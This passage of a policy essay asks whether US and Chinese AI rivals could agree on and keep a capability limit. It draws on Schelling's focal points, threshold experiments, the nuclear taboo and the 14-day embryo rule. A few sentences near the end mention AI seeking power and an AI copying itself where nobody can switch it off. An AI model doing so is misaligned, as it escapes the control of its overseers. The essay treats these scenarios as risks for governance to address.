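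At the current rate of progress, models gain two doublings in 7.2 months, so a line that moved this easily would not slow anyone down. If a system had to run unchallenged for six months before it set a precedent, the line would take two years to move from 40 hours to 160. That would slow the rivals down but not stop them. The same is true if the line moves only a little each time. If each system that the rivals tolerate moved the line by a tenth of a doubling, ten systems would move it by a full doubling, and there is no reason it would stop there.

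Manheim illustrates this on the forum LessWrong with an old joke. A reservoir's managers respond to falling water by moving the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down another five feet. Manheim thinks red lines are useful only when there is force behind them, and that drawing new ones without it is at best unhelpful.

Rivals could avoid both problems by responding as soon as a system might be over the line, at L − w, but they would then make many false accusations. Suppose measured horizons are within a factor of two of the truth 95 per cent of the time, and the errors, counted in doublings, follow a bell curve. A model with a true horizon of 15 hours, which nobody objects to, would measure above 20 hours about one time in five. With four tests of such models a year, the first false alarm would come after a little over a year on average. If the rivals waited for a measurement of 80 hours,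 even a model exactly at the line would set off an alarm only one time in forty, or once in ten years on average.

False alarms would probably come in clusters, because the same badly chosen tasks would affect every model. They would also do more harm than you would expect from the numbers. A developer that has kept to the limit and suffers sabotage anyway will conclude that its rival has abandoned the agreement. As in the stag hunt, a side that expects the other to cross the limit does best to cross it too.

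The history of land grabs gives some idea of which outcome is most likely. States usually put up with small seizures, which suggests that they wait for undeniable breaches. But Altman's data since 1918 contain only about seven cases in which states took a rival's territory slice by slice, including Germany in the 1930s and several countries in the Spratly Islands. Most land grabs seem to have been single gains, after which the new border held.

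That is mildly encouraging for a vague line, since it suggests that rivals can tolerate one breach without inviting an endless series. A vague line may be harder to hold for AI, though. A government has to decide to seize a second piece of land, and it takes a new risk each time. AI companies improve their models in the ordinary course of business, so the next step will come unless somebody decides to prevent it.

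### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Rivals might hold back without being threatened if they thought going too far would bring disaster on all of them. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with a game about climate change in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

Groups of ten students bought chips for a common pool. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Ten groups played under each condition. The students could propose a target for the group and pledge contributions beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

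When the threshold is known, a group can reach it if each member buys 15 chips for €6. A student who expects the others to do this should do it too, because withholding even one chip would cost that student €15. The game is therefore much like a stag hunt.

When the threshold is uncertain, each extra chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the student who buys the chip, and the student also receives 5 cents from the chip itself. An expensive chip costs €1, so the uncertainty turns the game into a prisoners' dilemma, in which the buyer loses 80 cents although the group as a whole gains €2 for the €1 spent.

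The students behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold. When they didn't know it, cooperation collapsed and the loss became almost inevitable, even though the students had agreed on ambitious targets. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a version with a known threshold and an uncertain loss, and cooperation suffered little.

Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). They found a dividing line between narrow ranges, where groups often avoided the loss, and wide ones, where they almost never did. With the payoffs of the first experiment, an expensive chip pays for itself if €15 divided by the width of the range, plus 5 cents, is at least €1, so the range can be no wider than about 16 chips. Halving the original range of 100 would not have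 changed a selfish player's best choice, but cutting it to 15 would have changed it completely.

Restraint between AI rivals resembles this game if the main danger is one that would harm everyone, such as losing control of a system far more capable than people. Giving up some capability is then like buying a chip, since one side bears the loss and all sides are safer. The experiments suggest that rivals will agree to a common goal but do little to meet it if they know only vaguely where the danger begins.

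Higher stakes could change this. If the students had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, an expensive chip would have been worth buying even though the threshold could have been anywhere between 100 and 200. A government that thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has a strong selfish reason to stay well away from the danger, even if it doesn't know exactly where the danger begins. But the students all knew the odds and the size of the loss, while governments disagree about both, and a government that sees little danger has little selfish reason to hold back.

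In other respects, the game is easier than the real problem. A student who kept the money took nothing from the others, whereas a company that moves ahead in AI may take its rivals' customers, and a state may gain a military advantage. The students also succeeded or failed by their combined total, so a generous member could make up for a selfish one. If the danger comes from the single most capable system, restraint by other developers cannot make up for the one that builds it. On the other hand, the real problem involves fewer than ten rivals if only the leading companies or states matter, and they can watch and punish each other for years, which the students could not.

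The experiments don't show that rivals can solve the problem by agreeing on an exact number. The students' threshold worked because missing it automatically cost them money. If rivals set a limit of 40 hours, they still won't know where the danger begins, and a developer that goes to 41 will lose nothing unless somebody penalizes it.

### Keeping a rival guessing

Uncertainty can encourage restraint when whoever goes too far bears the consequences. Schelling observed that a vague commitment invites small challenges, but that it "can work both ways". If a country sometimes reacts when it doesn't have to, others are less tempted to exploit the loopholes in its commitments. He suggested that if the country can't set up a reliable tripwire, an occasional booby trap might do nearly as well. His example was Quemoy, an island close to the Chinese coast that was held by the government on Formosa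 (Taiwan). The Eisenhower administration announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether it looked like part of an assault on Formosa itself.

The 40-hour example shows how this could work. Suppose a developer knows only that its rival will respond somewhere between 20 and 80 hours, and thinks every point in that range equally likely on the scale of doublings. Each doubling beyond 20 hours is worth g to the developer. A response wipes out this gain and adds a penalty C. If the developer plans to stop x doublings above 20 hours, the chance of a response is x/2, and its expected payoff is:

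(1 − x/2) × g × x − (x/2) × C

This is highest at x = 1 − C/(2g), or at x = 0 if the penalty is large enough to make the formula negative.

| Penalty on top of losing the gain | Where the developer does best to stop |
|---|---|
| None | 40 hours |
| Worth as much as one doubling | 28 hours |
| Worth two doublings or more | 20 hours |

If the developer knew the response would come at exactly 80 hours, it would go to just under 80 whatever the penalty. Keeping the developer uncertain about the threshold at least halves the level it reaches.

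Moving in small steps does not help the developer here. After each safe step, less of the range is left, so the next step is more likely to bring a response. The developer also has more to lose, so it stops at the same point as before. But this holds only if the rival responds without warning and at full strength. If the rival complains first, the developer can keep going until it hears a complaint and then step back, like Schelling's intruder who calls the trespass an accident.

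Few governments would want to launch a surprise attack on another nuclear power's data centres over a system that may not have broken any rule. They might prefer to start with a smaller response. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited, but it suggests that states may come to expect frequent small responses and keep developing AI anyway, much as a company budgets for fines.

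Deliberate ambiguity also conflicts with an agreement in which both sides promise to observe the same limit, because a developer that wants to comply needs to know what the limit is. If the written limit is 40 hours but a developer has to stay below 20 to be safe from a response, it has in effect accepted a limit of 20, and it may reasonably ask why the agreement doesn't use that number.

### Arbitrary lines that hold

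Laws often draw lines through continuous ranges. In most countries people become adults on their eighteenth birthday, although nobody matures overnight. The line stays where it is even though everyone agrees that one day makes no difference. Britain lowered its age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970, in a single step by Act of Parliament, not gradually as officials made exceptions.

An age limit has two advantages that a limit on AI would lack. A birth certificate shows whether someone has reached the required age, and one authority can set the limit for everyone and enforce it. Rival countries could come closer to the first advantage by replacing "human level" with a fixed score on a fixed test. The second is harder to get because no authority can impose a limit on both the United States and China.

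International borders show that an arbitrary line can survive. Roth's *The Virtues of Bright Lines* describes how the legal order based on the United Nations Charter treated each existing state as representing everyone in its territory. States usually kept to this presumption even where it took "a feat of ideological imagination" to believe it. The alternative was to ask which peoples deserved which land. That question had no agreed answer, and many armed groups had claims. The break-up of Yugoslavia later strained the presumption.

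Schelling made a similar point about lines of latitude in passages from *Arms and Influence* that appear in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). He wrote that they are "merely lines on a map, but they are on everybody's map". He also thought that negotiators often have too many possibilities to choose from, and that something like the standard contract for buying a house can help by leaving them less to argue about. A widely used AI test could serve as such a standard. Rivals might accept a round number on it because it was already there, without either believing it was exactly right.

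Borders have had time to become familiar, however, while AI tests quickly become obsolete. When models solve nearly every task, the rivals have to agree on a new test and decide what score on it corresponds to the old limit. The side that wants a looser limit can argue for a higher score each time, and nobody will be able to prove that it is wrong. An arbitrary limit on AI would therefore need a test that lasts, or a rule for replacing the test that both sides accept before they know which of them will benefit.

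### Fences short of the danger

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggested stopping well before the point where stopping matters. He imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi might accept, since he would still be almost perfectly peaceful and could give the money to charity. But each pill would leave him with less reason to refuse the next. The original Gandhi may therefore do best to choose a stopping point in advance, say at 95 per cent of his original reluctance, and to bind himself so that he would lose a lot by taking any more pills. Alexander called such a stopping point a Schelling fence.

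The fence matters because Gandhi can't trust his later self to stop anywhere else, not because anything terrible happens at 94 per cent. AI companies have a similar problem, since each more capable model brings in money, investors and employees whose jobs depend on the next one. A company willing to stop at human level today may be less willing once it gets there.

Rivals would have to set the limit far below the level they want to prevent. If they wait for a measured horizon of twice the limit, the true horizon could by then be four times the limit. If they then need six months to respond, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow by a further factor of about 3.2, which could bring it to nearly thirteen times the limit. To be sure of stopping systems before they reached a working year of 2,000 hours, the rivals would have to set the limit at about 160 hours, or a month of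 work.

A fence this far back would rule out many useful and apparently safe systems. It would also be hard to enforce, since everyone could see that the first breach had done no harm. Gandhi only has to commit himself, but a government would have to convince its rival that it would take a serious risk over a harmless breach. Altman warns that a clear declaration "is no panacea" and thinks tripwires are often the best tool. For example, the Western garrison in Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an attack on it would have drawn the Western powers into the fighting. An AI agreement might similarly use an automatic penalty, such as stopping chip deliveries to any developer whose measured horizon passed the limit. This would work only against developers that buy their chips from others.

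Rivals who rely on a limit also have to avoid focusing on it too much. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to prevent an Iranian bomb "focused unduly" on setting a red line. He thinks Cold War debates about arms control had a similar fault, because people looked for loopholes in the agreements and paid too little attention to Soviet aims. A company that goes slightly past a limit because its new model turned out better than expected is less alarming than one that stays just below it while building enough data centres to go far beyond. A rule that considers only whether a company has crossed the limit would punish the first company and ignore the second.

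## Would rivals in unequal positions accept the same line?

Any limit on AI would suit some rivals better than others, because some are further along. Schelling thought rivals might still agree. He wrote that when they have to find a limit without proper negotiation, one that discriminates against one side "may be the only one on which their expectations can be coordinated".

Schelling imagined two parachutists who land some distance apart, can't communicate, and dislike walking. Their map shows a single house. The one who landed further from it has the longer walk but no way to propose a fairer meeting place. In one version, A knew where B was, but B knew nothing about A. Most B's stayed where they were, and almost all A's walked the whole way.

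Schelling also had groups of three players, called A, B and C, each write those letters in any order. If all three lists matched, the player whose letter came first won $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Alphabetical order gave C the smallest prize, but 14 of 16 C's chose it, along with 9 of 12 A's and 10 of 12 B's. At those rates, an A, a B and a C picked at random would all write ABC about 55 per cent of the time, compared with a 3 per cent chance of matching if each ordered the letters at random.

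Speaking first can help too. In another of his games, one player proposed the letter that paid him best, and the organiser then stopped all communication. Eight of the nine people who received the proposal chose that letter. A 2020 review by Isoni and colleagues describes a later experiment with a similar result, in a game where one player would get 600 points and the other 200. Without messages, pairs settled on the first player's preferred outcome 19 per cent of the time. When the first player could send a non-binding message, the figure was 96 per cent.

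Washington and Beijing can both send messages, though, so neither can count on making the only proposal.

### Unequal prizes in the laboratory

Schelling's samples were small and informal, and later experiments have given his claim less support. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, ran the X-or-Y experiment mentioned earlier, in which a difference of ten cents between the players' prizes cut the chance of a match from 64 to 38 per cent. With larger differences, the chance was 46 per cent when the prizes were $5 and $6, and 47 per cent when they were $5 and $10, both below the 50 per cent that tossing coins would have given.

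The players failed in two ways. With ten cents at stake, those who stood to gain from X chose it less often than those who stood to lose, as if each were giving way to the other. With larger differences, most players on both sides chose the letter that paid them more.

Higher stakes don't seem to help when the prizes are unequal. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes led people to match on the obvious option more often, but only when both players would get the same amount. Groups may do a little better than individuals. The 2020 review describes an experiment in which teams of two chose the obvious option more often than single players, especially when the prizes were nearly equal. That is mildly encouraging, since governments and companies usually decide in groups.

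Schelling's claim was better supported when the experiment looked more like bargaining. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) used an earlier version of the game with discs on a table, in which the players could not exchange proposals. The simplest games had two discs. Each player privately claimed one, and if both claimed the same disc, both got nothing. In some games one disc lay near each player's base, and in others the layout gave no such hint. The table shows what share of the available money players could expect to earn.

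| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | No hint in the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

As Schelling predicted, when the discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three-quarters of the players on each side claimed the nearer one, even when it was the smaller prize. But the hint helped less as the prizes became more unequal, and at 10 to 1 it made no significant difference.

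A further experiment in the review tests whether this happens because the payoffs are unequal or because the players want different options. In an ordinary conflict, a wife wants to meet for pizza and her husband wants curry. In the "pizza night" game, both restaurants serve pizza, so she will enjoy the evening more than he does wherever they meet. The payoffs are just as unequal, but neither of them has a reason to prefer one restaurant over the other. People matched more often in this game than in the ordinary conflict, even when one player got 17 and the other 4. Inequality made matching somewhat harder, but conflict over which option to choose had a larger effect.

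A follower in AI might accept a line that leaves it behind if every possible line would do the same. Agreement is much harder if one line favours the leader and another favours the follower.

Rivals may not find it easier to agree on a line when neither knows what the other stands to gain. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* by telling players only their own payoffs. The players couldn't ignore that information, although it was useless for guessing what the other would do, and the layout had only a small effect.

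Repetition helps players with unequal payoffs coordinate. In *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026), an experiment from Shandong University, pairs played 20 rounds of a game in which they could match on any of three options. One favoured the first player, one favoured the second, and the third gave both the same but less in total. Pairs with the most unequal payoffs matched least often at first, but they improved with practice. The most common solution was to take turns. Rivals can't easily take turns with a limit on AI, because a leader that gives up its lead this year can't expect to get it back next year. They could still trade across issues, for example by accepting a cap in return for better access to chips or markets.

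### A leader and a follower

Suppose two rivals improve at the same pace, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. The leader's best model has a horizon of 27 hours, and the follower is two doublings behind, at about 7 hours. The size of the gap is only an example, but it shows how much depends on where "human level" falls.

| Where the line falls | When the leader stops | When the follower draws level |
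|---|---|---|
| Below both of them | now | never |
| 27 hours, the leader's present level | now | in 7 months |
| 40 hours, a working week | in 2 months | in 9 months |
| 2,000 hours, a working year | in 22 months | in 30 months |

The first row shows what follows if AI has already passed human level, as the four academics argued in *Nature* in February 2026. The best models then had horizons not far from the follower's 7 hours, so by that standard both sides have passed the line and have to stop. Neither is likely to delete its existing models, so the limit works as a freeze, and the leader keeps its fourfold advantage as long as the limit lasts.

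In the other rows, the follower is still below the line and can continue. The leader stops first, and then the gap closes. The follower does best if the line falls exactly where the leader is now, while the leader would prefer it much lower or much higher. At 2,000 hours, the leader still loses its advantage eventually, but it has almost two years to use it first.

A leader therefore has a reason to say that everyone has already passed human level or that it is still far off, while a follower has a reason to say that the leader has just reached it. Both can cite credible definitions of human level.

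A payoff table shows the conflict more exactly. Suppose a limit that holds is worth 5 to each side in safety, and the present gap is worth 2 to the leader and −2 to the follower. If the two sides choose different readings, no limit holds and the gap remains.

| Reading of "human level" | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both say they have already passed it (a freeze) | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Both say it is a 40-hour horizon (a common cap) | 5 | 5 |
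| They disagree (no limit) | 2 | −2 |

As in the pizza-or-curry problem, both sides prefer either limit to none, but the leader prefers the freeze and the follower prefers the cap. The cap is appealing because it treats both sides equally, and people in bargaining experiments often settle on equal terms. But the leader may not see the cap as equal, since the leader starts ahead and would be the only one giving anything up.

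The result depends on how dangerous the two sides think AI is. If safety is worth only 1 to each side, the leader gets 1 from the cap and 2 from having no limit, so it will accept only the freeze. A follower that expects to stay behind will also accept the freeze, which gives it −1 instead of −2. But a follower that thinks it has an even chance of overtaking the leader values the race at 0 and will reject the freeze, so no line is acceptable to both sides, however obvious it is.

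The leader will accept a common cap only if it believes the danger outweighs its lead, and the follower only if its hopes of winning aren't too high. Export controls affect both conditions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which belongs to the company's second tier. In the week of the leaders' November meeting, the US Commerce Department also moved to restrict China's use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. If such controls work, the follower will take longer to catch up, and the leader will give up less by accepting a cap. But the follower may then see the cap as a disguised freeze, and demand chips in return for signing.

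American officials speak as if the lead were very valuable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to the same report, called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

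Companies face the same problem. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. According to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump at first responded to calls for restraint by describing fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while China's leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" to give America one. Both sides softened their language within weeks, but the episode suggests that each side first asks whom a proposed limit would help.

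### One dialogue with two names

Rivals who are willing to accept a limit must still recognise the same one, and what seems obvious in one country may not in another. The 2020 review describes an experiment in which American and Indian players had to pick the same colour out of three, two with unequal payoffs and one with equal payoffs. The Indians were more likely to follow the hint when the experimenters drew attention to an unequal option, while the Americans responded more strongly when the equal option was highlighted.

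The United States and China do not even use the same word for the technology. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss "risks and benefits related to SI", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to discuss "risks and benefits related to AI". The two texts are otherwise almost identical.

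The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing evidently didn't feel bound by this. Its own announcement said "AI" throughout, and days later a Chinese spokesperson offered further exchanges through "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The difference hasn't stopped the talks, since both sides know that the two names refer to the same meetings.

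The American government's new usage does more damage to "superintelligence" as a marker for a limit. Until September the word meant AI far beyond human ability, and "no superintelligence" was a short description of the most popular limit near human level. Under the new usage, the same rule would ban a spam filter. It is as if one side in the Second World War had started calling all its artillery shells "gas". People who remembered the old meaning would still have understood the rule "no gas", but neither side could have been sure which meaning the other had in mind.

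Negotiators can fix this in a written treaty by defining the term, and they could copy the wording of the Statement on Superintelligence. But a written definition is less useful for tacit bargaining, where the parties depend on a phrase that everyone already understands. The renaming can also mislead people about what an agreement covers. When an American official says that "SI" must not act alone, a listener could easily think that the two governments have set a limit on superintelligence.

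### The understanding in Shenzhen

In November, Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders wanted people to have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", using "SI" to mean AI of any kind. He said it should not be autonomous in major military actions, and that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

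China's published account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, and it presents this as Xi's view of what the countries should do, not as an agreement between them. The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one contains a rule specific enough to be broken.

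Even that rule is vague, because "major" and "involved" are both matters of degree. An officer is involved in the decision whether they have ten seconds to approve a list of targets or spend a day choosing them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

The Shenzhen understanding has a precedent. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. That limit is closer to Schelling's "no gas", because nuclear weapons are already a separate category and the rule allows no exceptions. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, covers many more weapons but is less clearly defined.

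### What Beijing means by control

Chinese officials usually describe the limit they want as human control and rarely mention human-level capability. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China and the United States should keep AI development under human control and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

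Chinese technical writing shows that this can include the danger of AI escaping control. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, lists the possibility that AI will one day seek power and try to take control from humans. That year, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other prominent Chinese scientists met Western colleagues in Beijing and called for red lines, including one that would forbid AI from copying or improving itself without human approval.

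So the two countries' experts share some fears, but keeping AI under control is different from limiting it to human level. A system that outperforms every scientist might still obey its operators, and a much weaker one might copy itself to a server where nobody can switch it off. This means a government can promise to keep AI under control and go on making it more capable. A follower can therefore support the principle without giving up its chance to catch up. The principle also suits a leader, so China's position doesn't show that its concern about control is insincere.

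Beijing also objects to limits that others draw without it. On 16 November, a few days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not divide the field by ideology or form closed circles (界面, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026, "Foreign ministry: all parties should work together on AI development and governance, and should not form closed, exclusive circles"). China would presumably be as suspicious of a definition of human level written in California, especially one that left American companies ahead.

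Washington is wary of global rules. The Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summarizes the two leaders' positions on the day they met in Shenzhen.

The governments' agreements so far cover how they use AI, not how capable it can be. This probably made agreement easier. A rule that a person must approve a major attack restricts the leader and the follower about equally, and it doesn't affect how soon the follower catches up. It would also allow either government to build an AI that outperforms all its generals, as long as a person approved any major attack.

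## How have comparable lines fared?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the smallest are less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Most countries that allow research on human embryos limit it to the first 14 days, although an embryo develops continuously. Diplomats met at Geneva in 1932 to ban "offensive" weapons but never agreed on what the word meant. In 1922 five naval powers accepted maximum sizes for ships and guns, and they mostly kept to them for fourteen years while competing hard just below the limits.

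These four cases give some idea of which of the five tests drawn from Schelling's argument a line can fail and still hold.

### Nuclear weapons of every size

Schelling returned to the nuclear line in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). Some military planners thought small nuclear weapons should be exempt from the taboo on nuclear use, but it covered them too. Schelling pointed out that "conventional" in "conventional weapons" can mean either ordinary or settled by convention.

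President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tried to break the convention against using nuclear weapons. In February 1953 Dulles told the National Security Council that America should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other bombs. In October he said the government had to remove the taboo "somehow or other". Weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy paper under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons to be as available as other munitions. In March 1955, during a crisis over the island of Quemoy, he said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

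Schelling read these statements as attempts to persuade, and thought they failed because a tacit convention exists in people's minds, where a government can't simply cancel it. Using an atomic bomb might have worked better. In 1954 Dulles and Admiral Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed dropping atomic bombs to save a besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina, partly to make such bombing internationally acceptable. A Chinese invasion of Quemoy would have offered an even better opportunity, because American nuclear artillery could have hit troops at sea, with no civilians nearby, and European allies might have approved. China didn't invade, so the taboo's opponents never got that opportunity.

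By 1964 the official view had reversed. President Johnson said that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that no nation had used one for "19 peril-filled years". The number of years impressed Schelling because Johnson was treating them as an investment that a single use would destroy. A line tends to move when rivals tolerate breaches, but each crisis in which they observe it gives them more to lose by crossing it.

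People also protected the line by rejecting weapons that came too close to it. The neutron bomb was a design for a small nuclear weapon that would kill mainly by radiation, with relatively little blast. In the early 1960s, its opponents argued that commanders would be tempted to use it because it seemed less terrible, which would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and other weapons. This argument later helped keep the bomb out of production under President Carter.

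Opponents of peaceful nuclear explosions used similar reasoning. Engineers wanted to blast out harbours and canals, but critics feared that the world would get used to nuclear explosions. In the 1970s someone proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts reject this idea unanimously, without feeling any need to argue. They gave up some benefits to keep the line simple, but there were other ways to dig canals and generate power, whereas under a cap on AI, companies would have to give up their main product.

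The Soviet Union recognised the line without admitting it. In the 1960s it officially held that a war in Europe could not stay non-nuclear, but it spent heavily on aircraft to carry conventional bombs, which would have been useless in a war that was bound to go nuclear. Schelling called this arms control, "even if inexplicit, even if denied". The Soviets later lost a war in Afghanistan, and as far as Schelling could tell, no one even discussed using nuclear weapons there.

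### Did the line cause the restraint?

Fear of retaliation explains part of this record. Schelling conceded that the United States and the Soviet Union held back from attacking each other mainly because the other could strike back. His evidence for a tradition comes from wars against countries without nuclear weapons, such as those in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and the Falklands.

Historians can also offer other reasons for restraint in those wars. In 1950 the American stockpile was small, Korea had few targets that suited an atomic bomb, and China had a nuclear-armed ally in the Soviet Union. Schelling agreed that there may have been "more than enough reasons" for not using the bomb in Korea. He couldn't recall anyone in Washington at the time worrying about spoiling a tradition of non-use. The tradition can't explain the restraint of its first years, when luck may have mattered more. American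 and South Korean troops were trapped around Pusan in 1950, and the landing at Inchon rescued them before anyone had to decide whether to use the bomb.

Public opinion may also support the line against using nuclear weapons less strongly than it appears to. The political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. When a nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one, about half preferred the nuclear strike. This suggests that many people oppose using nuclear weapons because they expect them to be unnecessary or harmful, and would reconsider if the advantage were large enough.

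Even Schelling did not always treat the line against using nuclear weapons as absolute. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) describes a memo he wrote for President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should do so to send a message about risk, not to win a battle. Gavin takes this to include being ready for a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought the idea would fail because the Soviets might answer three bombs with six, and the Americans would then reply with twelve. Nitze's objection is close to Schelling's own argument that there is no natural stopping place after the first bomb.

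Gavin also argues that Cold War strategists were wrong to think military technology and timetables had dragged Europe into the First World War. Most historians now attribute the war to deliberate political choices. He doesn't use this to explain nuclear non-use, but it suggests a possible explanation, which is that leaders seldom wanted anything badly enough to use the bomb for it.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and nobody can rerun the Cold War without the taboo, so it's unclear how much of the restraint came from the line itself. The record does show that a line can survive even when the weapons on either side of it overlap in size.

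### Fourteen days

The line in embryo research looks more like a line through AI capability, because it divides a gradual process. Researchers must stop growing a human embryo after 14 days or when the "primitive streak" appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a band of cells that marks the beginning of the body's axis, and after it forms the embryo can no longer split into twins. An American advisory board proposed the line in 1979, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock did the same in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990.

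The primitive streak can be hard to see, so British law also sets a limit in days. The legal scholar Jonathan Montgomery explains in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017) that the law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, whatever the embryo looks like. Warnock liked the number for the same practical reason. Cook quotes her in *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* as saying that "everyone can count up to 14". Warnock admitted that the committee might have chosen a slightly different number.

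The committee that proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research also considered later limits. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to develop, and another option was 22 or 23 days, when a central nervous system begins to form. The committee did not claim that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, describes the rule as a compromise between groups with radically different views, who could accept the same limit without agreeing on the reason for it. Day 14 became the uniquely obvious choice only after official committees had chosen it. Almost every country that expressly permits embryo research now uses a version of the rule.

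For decades the 14-day rule barely restricted researchers. When Britain adopted it, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, writes that the limit was "truly academic" for most of its life.

That changed in 2016, when teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for almost two weeks. Both stopped by day 14. British law required the Cambridge team to stop, but the American team, which faced no such law, was following an international norm, as *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* explains. So the first researchers to reach the limit kept to it.

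Pressure to move it began almost at once. From about day 28 researchers can study tissue that patients donate after a miscarriage or an abortion, although it is hard to get. Between day 14 and day 28 they can see very little, and many scientists believe that this period could explain some miscarriages and birth defects. By 2018 an article was asking in its title, *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*

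In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its 14-day limit on growing human embryos and did not set a new one (*Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body*, Scientific American). Members of the society's working group explain the decision in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021). Most of them favoured an extension and some objected, but all eventually agreed that a blanket ban could block important research. A country with broad public support and suitable laws could now consider longer experiments case by case. The group also recorded arguments for waiting, including that scientists had only just become able to study the second week of development and that they still owed the public an account of what the original compromise had achieved.

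Official bodies then began to propose longer limits. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days, according to *Human embryo research*, by the law firm Bristows. In 2024 Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), called for an extension, also to 28 days according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a maximum of 30 days, partly to give researchers more scope to study how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes. Under its proposal, each project would also have its own enforceable limit. The British limit is still 14 days because only Parliament can change the law.

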